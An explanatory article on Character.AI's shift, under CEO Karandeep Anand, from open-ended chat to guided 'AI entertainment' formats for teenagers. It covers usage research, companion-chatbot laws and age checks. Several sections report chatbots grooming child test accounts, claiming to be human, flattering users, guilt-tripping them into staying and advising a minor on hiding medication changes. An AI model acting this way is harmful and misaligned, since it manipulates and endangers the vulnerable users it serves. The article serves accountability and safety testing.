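# Karandeep Anand's plan to move Character.AI's teenage users from chatbots to "AI entertainment"

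## Anand's claim that Character.AI is entertainment, not companionship

Character.AI is an app and website where people talk with AI characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, started the company in 2021, and by October 2024 more than 20 million people a month were using it. Each AI persona is called a Character, and users make most of them. The maker writes a name, a short description and a greeting, which is the Character's opening message and sets the scene for both the user and the language model that writes the replies. The maker can also add a much longer definition, but *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) found one in only 4% of cases. Anyone who opens a public Character can type whatever they like, and the Character answers in its own manner, often with gestures and facial expressions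 written into the text. This open-ended chat has no fixed plot, set choices or end.

In August 2024 Google hired both of Character.AI's founders and licensed the company's technology, while Character.AI kept the app. The deal was worth $2.7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*.

Two months later Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide after weeks of intense conversation with a Character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In December 2024 two more families sued jointly, accusing the company of exposing their children to sexual content and encouraging self-harm and violence. Parents in Colorado and other states later sued too. In January 2026 news outlets reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several of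 the others.

Karandeep Anand became chief executive of Character.AI in June 2025. CNN reported that he had spent 15 years at Microsoft and six at Meta, where he was a vice-president and head of business products. It also reported that he had been a board adviser to Character.AI, which had about 70 employees when he took over. By that autumn the app had more than 6 million daily users, who spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on it. In October 2025 Anand announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat and get stories, video and other creative formats instead.

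### What Anand means by entertainment

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, for the sake of the relationship itself. Role-play is acting out a fictional scene in which the user also plays a part. Entertainment, in the ordinary sense, is whatever people do for fun or to pass the time, and "AI entertainment" is Anand's name for the whole product. One long conversation can be companionship, role-play and entertainment at once, because role-play describes what happens in the text, entertainment describes why someone opened the app, and companionship describes what the Character has come to be for that person.

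In an interview with WIRED in August 2025, Anand said that companionship was "the wrong way to look at" Character.AI because people use the app for role-play. He said companionship made up less than 20% of use, a figure from an internal report based on users' own answers, and he named video games as the competition. A month earlier he had told CNN that he wanted people to make up stories with Characters instead of scrolling through "brain rot" on social media. By 2026 he had a slogan, which he gave to themediabrain in *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*: "Think if Roblox, TikTok, and Wattpad had a baby". Roblox hosts games that its players build, and Wattpad hosts fiction that its readers write. Anand bases the comparison on his view that more people engage with the fan culture around a film or series than with the original, and that younger audiences want to take part in a story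 as well as watch it.

Under its founders, Character.AI trained its own large language models to "bring personalized superintelligence to everyone on Earth". Anand told WIRED that the company "gave up" on those aspirations, and it now relies increasingly on open-source models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, as Futurism recounted. A firm that builds on models anyone can download cannot easily compete on the intelligence of its chatbot. Character.AI still had its Characters, the people who made them and an audience. Anand has said that the Google deal gave the company "insane clarity" about entertainment. The new focus was therefore a business decision as well as an observation about users, which is a reason to check the observation against evidence that the company did not produce.

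### What users build and what they report

The best support for Anand's claim is that many Characters come from known fandoms. Lee and Joseph collected 2.1 million English-language greetings between July 2024 and January 2025, starting from creators featured on the home page and following the links from one user to the next. They then searched the greetings and the Characters' names for people and titles from known fandoms. They matched 25.5% of Characters to a fandom on a strict count and 53.8% on a loose one. The strict count is probably low, since human checkers recognised a fandom in half of a small sample of greetings where the automated method had found none. Animated series, mostly anime, accounted for 39% of the interactions with fandom Characters, and video games for 17%.

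Six of the ten most-used Characters in the sample come from games or anime, as one would expect of an entertainment app. The ninth, with 197 million chats, is "Psychologist", who greets users by asking what brings them here today. The tenth is Itoshi Rin, a footballer from the anime *Blue Lock*, who is both fan fiction and a boyfriend, since his greeting begins "You and Rin have been dating for a while". Romance is also common in the wider sample, including school crushes, arranged marriages and quarrels with jealous partners, and emotional support is among the 15 most popular themes. Lee and Joseph stress that greetings show only what people build, and a user may take Rin's as the first line of a story or as an invitation to companionship.

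*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside the company, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked with at least three Characters. When asked to choose a single main purpose for their use, only 11.8% chose companionship. Anand's "under 20%" is therefore quite believable as an answer to that kind of question.

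But when the same people described their relationship with a Character in a few words of their own, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those whose main purpose was entertainment, 52.69% used relational language such as "friend" or "emotional support". The wording of the question may have raised this number, because two of its four examples ("friend, system, partner, tool") are companion words, and a respondent in a hurry could copy one without meaning much by it. The single-answer question, however, understates companionship, because people who came for the stories but stayed for the company could not give both reasons.

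A self-reported share of use can show what people regard as their main reason for opening the app, but not how many hours they spend on companionship, because a fifth of users may account for far more than a fifth of the time. It also misses attachments that users didn't seek or would be embarrassed to name. Anand's figure comes from an internal report, so outsiders cannot see how the question was worded or what other answers it offered.

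Chat logs avoid some of these problems. In the 2025 study, 237 participants also donated their chat histories, a total of 4,664 sessions, which Zhang and colleagues used language models to summarise and sort. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of sessions and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. But these figures include some fiction, which weakens them as evidence against Anand's claim. In one conversation filed under emotional support, the user asks a wise being for the courage to carry on a legacy in the middle of a war, or something close to it, which is plainly a scene from a story. The researchers acknowledge that companion-like talk can be part of a narrative. Their counts per person are also hard to use. They report that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship conversation, but that the share was only 47.8% among donors who had not named companionship as their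 main purpose. That second group must be the great majority of donors, so the two percentages cannot both be correct under one definition of companionship conversation.

The logs contain a good deal that is not fiction. The chats in which users disclosed the most about themselves included discussions of emotional distress, suicidal thoughts and drug use. One user, who recalled being called "bad" by foster parents, asked whether the Character could be a pretend parent. Donors chose which chats to share and were on average more willing than other users to confide in a chatbot, so the proportions can't be assumed to hold for the whole app. The sample also includes no one under 18, and the logs end in January 2025, before Anand arrived.

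*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study that overlaps with Anand's tenure, surveyed 1,182 adult users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, between August 2025 and May 2026. Of these, 331 were still using chatbots. Among those 331, the number who described their relationship with Characters in companionship terms rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). Finer categories changed much less; "supportive companion", for example, went from 40.2% to 42.3%. More importantly, people who used the app intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for their initial companionship use. This complicates a claim based on why people come to the app, because someone who comes for entertainment can later use it for companionship. However, the study lost 63% of its first sample, mainly because many had left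 the survey site where the researchers recruited them.

The distinction between entertainment and companionship also seems to matter for users' well-being. In the 2025 survey, heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, while companionship as the main purpose was associated with lower well-being. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether using chatbots for companionship lowers well-being or lonely people are simply more likely to seek a companion. In the follow-up, however, people who kept up intensive use of any sort reported slightly lower well-being a year later, and they also spent less time with other people in person.

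| Measure | Who or what was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anand's internal figure | Users' own answers | Under 20% companionship |
| Main purpose, one answer allowed | 1,131 adult users | 11.8% companionship |
| Relationship in the user's own words | The same 1,131 users | 51.0% companion terms |
| The same, a year apart | 331 continuing users | 52%, then 66% companion terms |
| Characters tied to a fandom | 2.1 million greetings | 25.5% to 53.8% |

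### The boyfriend and the librarian

WIRED's reporter needed only a few minutes on the app to find an AI boyfriend. Anand could fairly reply that romance is among the most popular kinds of fiction, and that reading a love story doesn't give the reader a partner. The survey offers some support for this, because only 11.8% of respondents described their Character in romantic terms, while romantic role-play appeared in more than two-thirds of the donated sessions. The figures count different things, respondents and sessions, and the donors were an unusual group, but the gap suggests that many users who act out a love affair do not think they are in one. The reporter showed that the app supplies boyfriends on demand, but whether one is a companion depends on what the user does with him over the following months, which a first exchange can't show.

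Anand's own daughter used the app in a way that is harder to call entertainment. CNN reported in July 2025 that when the five-year-old got back from school, she and Anand would open the app so that she could chat about her day with favourite characters such as "Librarian Linda". Anand told TIME that November that this was another way of daydreaming, and that she tells stories with a Character she has created. He added that on subjects where she answered him hesitantly, "she talks to the chatbot a lot more openly". She used his account under his supervision, because the service does not admit children under 13.

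The conversation about school does not fit the definition of role-play, because although Linda is a fictional librarian, the girl speaks as herself about her own day. She tells Linda things that she hesitates to tell her father, which makes Linda a confidant, and confiding is one of the things that Zhang and colleagues measure when they study companionship. Children have always confided in dolls and imaginary friends, and having a father in the room greatly reduces the risk, but the story Anand tells to recommend the product is also his clearest description of companionship.

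In the WIRED interview, Anand answered such worries by pointing to the app's label, which states that the chat is role-play and entertainment. Because of it, he said, "you will never start going deep into that conversation" in the belief that the Character is an actual companion. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, contrasted that remark with the decision, two months later, to take chat away from teenagers. The company has continued to make the same argument about adults. When Pennsylvania sued it in 2026, alleging that its chatbots had practised medicine unlawfully, the company answered that Characters are fictional and that a notice in every chat tells users to treat what a Character says as fiction.

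A notice of this kind can correct the false belief that there is a psychologist at the other end, which is important for someone about to act on medical advice. Companionship, though, does not require a false belief. A person can know that Linda is software and still look forward to telling her things. Anand has come close to conceding this. In ThePrint's *AI safety can’t be an afterthought. It must be built into platforms* (2026), he compared attachment to Characters with parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that viewers form with people on television. Those bonds survive the knowledge that the person on the screen is an actor. The bond with a Character also appears to run both ways, because a Character answers at once and by name, which a television character does not. In the same month as the WIRED interview, Anand told the Financial Times that "you will have AI friends", who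 would not replace real ones but from whom people could learn something for real conversations. He would have little reason to make that prediction if he believed that companionship was simply the wrong way to look at the app.

### Why the label matters in law

Legislators defining companion chatbots have not adopted Anand's division. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243 and signed on 13 October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". This definition depends on what the system can do, not on what the company intends or most users want, so it would make no difference if companionship accounted for less than 20%, or even less than 2%, of use. The law firm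 Bass, Berry & Sims likewise advises that a chatbot's purpose is not the deciding factor outside the listed exemptions.

SB 243 has no exemption for fiction, role-play or entertainment, and only a narrow one for video games. To qualify, a bot must be a feature of the game and limit its replies to the game. It must also be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on any unrelated topic. Scaramouche, the most-used Character in Lee and Joseph's sample with 457 million chats, began as a character in the video game *Genshin Impact*. A Scaramouche bot inside the game might qualify, but the one on Character.AI would not, because users can tell it about a bad day at work. Character.AI would have a better case that a format with fixed choices and no free typing falls outside the law's definition of a companion chatbot, because it is harder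 to sustain a relationship through preset options.

The fiction notice does not exempt a service from SB 243 either, because the law itself requires companion platforms to say clearly that a chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. By default, it must remind users it knows are minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

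The federal GUARD Act would go much further and ban AI companions for minors outright. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it with a bipartisan group on 28 October 2025, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The digital-rights group EFF objected that the bill's definitions were broad enough to cover customer-service bots and search summaries. The Senate Judiciary Committee then unanimously approved the bill with a revised definition, under which the chatbot must simulate something interpersonal and sustained. The word "simulate" fits poorly with Anand's argument, because calling an AI boyfriend only role-play means saying that the relationship is simulated, which is what the definition describes.

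Anand nevertheless supports the bill. He welcomed it in the TIME interview, saying "This has to be regulated", and told themediabrain in 2026 that he and the company fully backed it, though he wanted Apple's and Google's app stores to check ages first. Supporting it required little change from Character.AI, which had announced its own ban on teenage chat the day after Hawley introduced the bill. The bill also addressed a commercial worry he raised with TIME, that young users would move to platforms that had not taken the same step. But if a law banned companions and permitted entertainment, someone other than Anand would decide which was which. Any format he offered teenagers would have to qualify as entertainment based on what it let them do with a Character.

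## What teenagers were offered in place of chat

### From two hours a day to none

Character.AI announced the change on 29 October 2025. From that day, users under 18 could spend at most two hours a day in open-ended chat. The company would lower the limit over the following weeks and remove chat altogether by 25 November, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the meantime, it would build other "ways to be creative" for teenagers, such as making videos, stories and streams with Characters.

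The company apologised to its teenage users in the same announcement. Anand said the decision would stand whatever the backlash, according to a Mashable report that Creative Collaboration reposted. aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* quotes him telling the New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment". For adults, chat remained the core of what he called entertainment.

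A company spokesperson said in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that, as part of the wind-down, Character.AI had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, posted notices in the app and on Reddit and Discord, and given young users lists of other forums and mental health resources. Halpern, a professor of bioethics at UC Berkeley, still feared that losing the chatbots could put some children at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked California to issue a public service announcement. That fear makes most sense if some teenagers had come to rely on their Characters for more than stories.

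The cut-off began on 24 November in the United States and then spread to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the date there as 25 November in *Character.AI*. Teenagers kept their accounts and the non-chat features. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* noted that they could also reread old conversations and generate images within safety limits.

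### How Stories works

The main replacement was Stories, a choose-your-own-adventure format. It launched the day teenagers lost chat and was the first format the company had made specifically for them, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. Adults could use it too. Most of the other formats offered to teenagers already existed.

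To make a story, a user picks two or three Characters and a genre, then either writes a premise or has the app generate one. The app produces an opening scene with an AI-generated illustration. The scene stops at a decision, and the option the user picks determines the next scene. Users can replay a story with different choices, and they can share it on the app's Feed to compare endings with friends.

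TechRadar's reviewer opened a ready-made template, *Cafés and Cloaks*, about a vampire princess who works in a magical café while hiding from the Royal Guards. Each segment had a picture, and the plot moved through "fixed waypoints" with three choices at each. The reviewer found this a bit restrictive and suggested that the company might need a middle ground between three options and unrestricted chat. That would restore some of the open-ended chat the company had just removed.

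An invented example shows how the format differs from chat. Suppose a 15-year-old chooses two Characters, a lighthouse keeper and a smuggler, picks mystery as the genre and types the premise "The lamp goes out on the night a ship is due." The app writes a scene in which the keeper finds that someone has drained the oil. It then lets her choose between searching the boathouse, questioning the smuggler and lighting a fire on the cliff. She picks the second without typing anything more, and the app writes the questioning, including her side of it, up to the next decision.

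In open-ended chat, the keeper's greeting might set up the same premise, and she would have to write her own part from then on. She might type that she is searching the boathouse. She might also type that her father hasn't spoken to her all week, and the keeper could talk with her about him for the rest of the evening. Stories gives her nowhere to type about her father once a plot is under way.

A teenager can still type about a personal problem in the premise box before a story begins. Unless a filter stopped her, she could write a premise about a girl whose father has stopped speaking to her and who asks a lighthouse keeper for advice. The keeper might then respond with sympathy, although she could reply only by choosing among the options on the screen. She could continue the conversation by starting a second story where the first ended, but this would be slow and awkward. The premise box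 therefore weakens any argument that Stories falls outside California's definition of a companion chatbot.

Accounts differ on whether a story's branches exist before the user reaches them. Trend Hunter's *Character.AI Stories Replaces Open Chat for Younger Users* describes preset options that keep every storyline within predetermined limits. But TestingCatalog's *Character AI Stories beta introduces genre selection and path selection* describes an early test version in which the app generates the follow-ups that let users influence a story's direction. Engadget likewise wrote that the AI guides the narrative.

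When a user writes the premise, the app has to generate the branches, because the company can't have prepared a plot for it. The app could in principle write every branch at the start, but a story with five decisions and three options at each would need 363 scenes after the opening one, and the user would see only five of them in one reading. Generating scenes as the user goes takes much less computation, unless the branches keep rejoining at the waypoints. For ready-made templates such as *Cafés and Cloaks*, however, the company could have written or checked every branch before any teenager opened them.

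### Videos, streams, books and microdramas

In most of the older formats, a Character performs and the user watches. Vodafone's *Character.ai*, a guide for parents, explains that AvatarFX makes photorealistic videos of Characters speaking or singing, and that a stream is a simulated livestream in which a Character talks about a topic the user chooses. Scenes are set-up situations involving Characters. The Feed is the home screen, where users follow creators, like stories and remix the highlights. *Character AI pivot to short video*, by the research firm Sacra, says that together these tools turn a private chat product into one where people make short clips and post them for others to scroll through.

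The guides differ on who could use Imagine, the image generator. TechRadar lists it among the features that under-18s kept, while Vodafone lists an "Imagine Gallery", which illustrates scenes, among the features of adult accounts. These may be two uses of one tool, with the adult version attached to chat. EMARKETER's report that minors could still generate images is consistent with this.

In April 2026 Character.AI launched Books, which turns out-of-copyright literary classics into interactive stories. According to Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Launches Interactive Books Platform for Classic Literature*, the company hoped that people who had interacted with a classic's characters would go on to read the book. Books relies more on a structured narrative than on open-ended chat, so it resembles Stories with a famous plot in place of the user's premise. It is unclear whether under-18s could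 use it. By September the company was also promoting Comics, which its post *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026) described only as "story-transforming". The same post announced that Anand was leaving for Disney.

Character.AI launched its microdramas, called c.ai Series, on 9 July 2026. Microdramas are very short, cheaply made serials filmed upright for phones. The first three were a summer romance, a paranormal horror story and a survival drama. *Character.AI's Latest Bet Is Microdramas That Talk Back* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that an in-house studio team made them, but that the company wants to eventually give users AI tools for making their own. When an episode ends, viewers can chat with its characters, question them about the plot or role-play new storylines with them.

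Only adults could have those conversations. It is less clear whether teenagers could watch the episodes. If they could, they would have had much less than the company was advertising, because its main selling point was that the Characters "do not disappear when the episode ends". The company also expected to learn from the chats which Characters people wanted to spend more time with. It had separated plot from conversation in Stories, but it used the plots in Series to lead adults into chats.

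| Format | What the user puts in | What comes out | Does a Character answer the user? | Open to under-18s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | Anything the user types or says | Replies from a Character | Yes | No, since November 2025 |
| Stories | Characters, genre, premise, then choices | Illustrated scenes | Only through set choices | Yes |
| AvatarFX | A Character to put on screen | A video of it speaking or singing | No | Yes |
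| Scenes | A situation for a Character | A set-up that others can open | Not for under-18s | Yes, without chat |
| Streams | A Character and a topic | A simulated livestream | No | Yes |
| Imagine | A request for a picture | An AI-generated image | No | Yes, with limits |
| Feed | Posts, likes and remixes | Other users' clips and stories | No | Yes |
| Books | A choice of classic | An interactive version of its plot | Within the plot | Unclear |
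| c.ai Series | Nothing, until the episode ends | Studio-made episodes | Yes, after each episode | Not the chat; episodes unclear |

### What remained of the old chats

The ban on chat remained in place through 2026, and the teenage version of the app came to be called Reading Mode. Quasa's *Character.AI چیٹس* (2026), an Urdu-language guide from August, summarises the company's help page on it. Under-18s could browse Characters and other material on the platform, reread their old chats, and make scenes, videos and new Characters.

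That last item settles, at least for 2026, a disagreement between reports from the previous autumn. The report that aggregoctt reposted said that minors would no longer be able to create chatbots or talk to them, while The Verge reported that they could still make Characters. Under Reading Mode, a 15-year-old could write a Character's personality and greeting but not chat with it. Teenagers could therefore enter their own words in a second place besides the premise box.

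Quasa's summary omits Stories, and *What is Character AI?*, a guide from the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, mentions only videos and scenes. A Welsh Government guide on Hwb, its education site, includes Stories. These are short summaries for parents and users, so leaving out Stories is weak evidence that the company had withdrawn it. When Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that all its services were still running.

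Anand said that teenagers' old chats could be used to make new audio and video stories, with prohibited content kept out. The company gave a similar assurance that Stories would not reuse sensitive content from earlier chats, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025). How much this protects a teenager depends on what counts as sensitive. A filter for sex and self-harm would catch some of the worst material, but a year of affectionate conversation with a fictional boyfriend might contain very little that broke a rule. A video made from those chats could continue the relationship with only the boyfriend speaking.

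Internet Matters notes that when Character.AI removes a Character for breaking its rules, users also lose their chats with that Character.

Internet Matters found that under-18s could still read Characters' greetings, even though they could not reply. Some greetings contained disturbing scenarios, and the Characters still on the site included versions of Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. Blocking the model's replies to teenagers did not filter the greetings, because other users had written them in advance.

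## Are guided formats safer than open-ended chat?

Anand never set out his case for the new formats in one place, but his interviews of October and November 2025 contain most of it. Pieced together, the argument runs:

1. Long open-ended chats may harm teenagers in ways that nobody yet understands.
2. The danger comes from the AI's role as a conversational partner.
3. Guided formats remove that role.
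4. Teenagers come to the app for role-play, so they will accept the substitute.
5. The company can tell which users are minors.

Even if stories and video are safer than chat, they could protect few teenagers if those who lost chat moved to other chatbots or entered a false date of birth to keep using it.

### Anand's reasons for ending teenage chat

Anand told Mashable that the ban was "the right thing to do" while the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers were unknown, and not a response to specific safety concerns. He cited OpenAI's acknowledgement, after a teenage user's suicide, that long conversations can become unpredictable. In his TIME interview he also cited research by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Sycophancy and long conversations could make each other worse. A Character that agrees with a teenager's low opinion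 of herself every evening for a year could do much more harm than one that agrees once.

He also told TIME that the lawsuits had nothing to do with the timing. In its announcement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company put more weight on outside pressure. It cited news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats, and about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". According to Nolan's (2025) *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, the Federal Trade Commission was then investigating seven companies, including Character.AI, over their chatbots' effects on children. Anand's denial concerned lawsuits, not regulators, so both accounts may be true. Still, the company had strong reasons to end teenage chat regardless of what the research on sycophancy had found.

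In its remark about content controls, the company allowed that chat might harm a teenager even if filters caught every sexual or violent reply. That fits badly with Anand's forecast to TIME, in which he was "pretty sure" that typed chat would return for teenagers once the technology allowed "more on-guard experiences". He had told Mashable that the decision would not change, but he was talking then about a backlash from users, not about better technology. Better guardrails would solve the problem only if the danger came from flaws in the old ones rather than from having an AI conversational partner at all.

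### What testers found in the chats

The most detailed evidence about teenage accounts before the ban is *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action with Heat Initiative in September 2025. Adult researchers opened accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten Characters likely to appeal to each child. They talked with each of the 50 Characters for 15 minutes, giving the child's age within the first five. They then talked for another 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 that had offered ideas and questions of their own. In about 50 hours of conversation, they counted 669 harmful replies, about one every five minutes.

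| Kind of harm | Replies counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult Characters told child accounts to hide a romance from their parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters claimed to be human, or to feel abandoned while the child was away |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A Character suggested staging a fake kidnapping |
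| Mental health risks | 58 | A Character explained how a 13-year-old could hide from her parents that she had stopped taking antidepressants |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A Character helped a 15-year-old plan to humiliate a transgender teenager |

The rate doesn't measure what an ordinary teenager would have encountered. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, dropped the less forthcoming Characters early, and counted every harmful reply separately, so one bad conversation could add many to the total. But the test showed that the filters allowed sexual role-play with accounts registered to children. A company spokesperson told Mashable that its safety team had reviewed the findings, tried to reproduce them, and concluded that some of the conversations broke the platform's rules and others did not. The team also refined some of its classifiers, the programs that flag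 forbidden content.

These results only partly support Anand's argument. The conversations lasted an hour or less, so they provide little evidence about long-term effects, and some of the harm appeared within minutes. Good content controls should have stopped the sexual, violent and hateful replies, which made up about two-thirds of the total.

The emotional manipulation is closer to what Anand described. When the researchers, all adults, took a break, many Characters sent messages prompting them to return, and all of the researchers felt some compulsion to keep talking. An Eeyore Character convinced one 13-year-old persona that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her. A list of forbidden words would not catch that remark, and it could hurt her only because she had told Eeyore about the party.

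Research on how companion apps handle goodbyes supports the same conclusion. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes work by Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School professor, who analysed 1,200 farewells across six popular apps, including Character.AI. He found that 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a suggestion that the user could not leave. These tactics, which are possible only in a product that replies to the user, increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times in a follow-up study.

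The non-profit Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (April 2025) rated Character.AI's risk "unacceptable" and advised against any use by under-18s. Its testers often met refusals when they typed sexual prompts from teenage accounts, but some found that the guardrails seemed to stop working in voice mode. They also found that Characters were sycophantic and could not distinguish when to encourage a user from when to disagree.

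In the same assessment, Common Sense Media credited the app with several benefits. Role-play and joint story-writing could "ignite imagination", and a Character could give sound advice about friendship or let teenagers talk about things they were not ready to tell anyone else. But it objected that users could not get these benefits without the risks, because the same Character would take up almost any subject and any kind of relationship. Stories is an attempt to separate the two. It keeps the story-writing but removes the chance to confide in a Character, which some teenagers had valued.

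### What Stories and the feed leave in place

Stories offers only set options once a plot has begun, so a Character has little chance to become a teenager's confidant. The design supports Anand's argument on this point.

The plots may still be unsuitable. The Kentucky Attorney General's lawsuit against the company and its founders, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), alleges that Stories shows under-18s "stories of explicit and romantic relationships and violence". ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* similarly complains that some stories use cartoon characters to act out "disturbing or inappropriate scenarios". Neither describes a particular story or explains how anyone found it, so these claims are much weaker evidence than the September test, which provided counts and transcripts. Running the same five personas through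 Stories would show whether harmful content had become rarer, but Anand offered TIME no evidence of that sort. He said his daughter's enthusiasm for the app's audiovisual features gave him confidence in the new formats, but that is evidence that children like the features, not that they are safe.

Another objection is that the feed, which TIME compared to TikTok's For You page, can keep a teenager awake even without a Character to talk to. Anand had complained about "brain rot" on social media a few months earlier. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing over chatbots, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that social media turns attention into a commodity, while AI companions can make money from the emotional intensity of the user's relationship with the product. On that view, moving teenagers from chat to a feed replaces one hazard with a more familiar and probably less personal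 one. Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, so he probably doesn't consider the risks of a feed trivial.

The comparison with TikTok is imperfect, because Character.AI's feed prompts viewers to remix the videos with their own Characters. The formats other than chat also took up a "much smaller percentage" of users' time, as Anand acknowledged in The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. But he was trying to change that, and told TIME he was willing to bet on building "more compelling experiences". If the new formats were safer partly because teenagers could easily stop using them, they would become less safe as the company made them more compelling. The automated classifiers and safety team that Anand had promised would moderate the feed could remove a disturbing video but would not limit how long anyone watched.

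### How teenagers responded

Anand told Mashable of teenage users, "They're coming to role-play, and they're coming to get entertained," and he expected the new formats to satisfy them. He was less sure in speaking to TechCrunch, saying that many teenagers would probably be disappointed and that he could not predict whether all of them would leave or some would move to the new formats. Earlier restrictions had driven some under-18s away, and he told The Verge that they had gone to platforms "which are not as safe".

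Harrison Dupré reports in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* that the announcement upset adults as well as self-declared minors. The company gave some young "power users" a grace period of several weeks beyond its deadline, during which they could chat for an hour at a time with Characters they already knew, according to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. The stated aim was to "help minimize disruption". Character.AI may also have wanted to keep loyal customers, but companies do not usually wean people off entertainment. The exception suggests that the company knew some of its heaviest teenage users would find a sudden end hard to bear.

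Jodi Halpern, the Berkeley bioethicist who had asked California for a public warning, welcomed the ban but worried about the abrupt separation. She told KQED that parents did not realise "their kids love these bots", and that a child might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had died. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the daily limits were better than stopping all at once, but he wanted a slower withdrawal and help for distressed teenagers in reaching clinicians. If Halpern and Torney are right about the attachments, there was good reason to end the chats, but little reason to expect a choose-your-own-adventure story to replace them.

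Some teenagers looked for another chatbot instead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found Reddit threads where teenage users pleaded for alternatives after the ban and small developers recruited users. Dennis Colley, who launched an app called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI, and estimated that his core users were 16 to 25. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said that users had come from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". His platform collected no age data and let people connect AI models without safety guardrails. The Bureau also found a popular bot looking for a "perfect suicide partner", and many of the apps it reviewed asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box.

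The Bureau does not estimate how many teenagers switched from Character.AI to these apps, and some of the apps are tiny. But a teenager who did switch may be worse off. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project represented Megan Garcia, called the scramble for these users "a race to the bottom". Anand's answer is to regulate the whole industry. That is sensible, but an American law would be much easier to enforce against Character.AI than against the developers the Bureau interviewed, who worked from Paris, London, Canada and Romania, some of them alone.

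### How the app identifies minors

Age assurance is any method of estimating or checking a user's age. Until late 2025 Character.AI relied on the date of birth that the user typed in. The new system adds several layers:

- An in-house model estimates age from the kinds of Characters a person chooses to chat with, together with other information from the site or outside it.
- Outside signals can include a verified adult account on another platform.
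- Anyone whom the model classes as a minor goes into the teenage version of the app.
- An adult whom it has misjudged can appeal to Persona, an outside verification firm, with evidence such as a government identity document.

The checks Anand described to TechCrunch also included facial recognition. He conceded to The Verge that somebody could get around any age check, and said the aim was better accuracy, not perfection.

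Garcia objected in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that the plan was "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved". Early reports partly supported her objection. ParentsTogether warned that new adult accounts faced no age check. Kentucky's attorney general, citing a December 2025 *60 Minutes* broadcast, said that after the company announced its changes, researchers had logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message to keep chatting.

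A successful login does not prove that the age model failed. A model that judges users by their choice of Characters has little data until they have chosen some, so a 14-year-old with a false date of birth could probably chat at first even if the model worked. A better test would keep such accounts open for several weeks and record how many the company caught, and how soon. It should also count the adults wrongly treated as children, because a stricter setting would flag more adults as well as more children.

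After Character.AI went bankrupt, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice with the bankruptcy court on 14 October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. They cited 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had said they were under 18, and warned that the company might have recorded minors' data as adults'. They set out nine conditions for any buyer, including effective age checks.

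A year earlier, Anand had told The Verge that fewer than 10% of users declared themselves under 18, which would be fewer than 2 million of the app's roughly 20 million monthly users. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because accounts remain after people stop using them. Neither includes minors who lied about their age. If the age model missed them, they could still use open-ended chat, and a buyer might treat their conversations as those of adults.

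### What supporters and critics made of the ban

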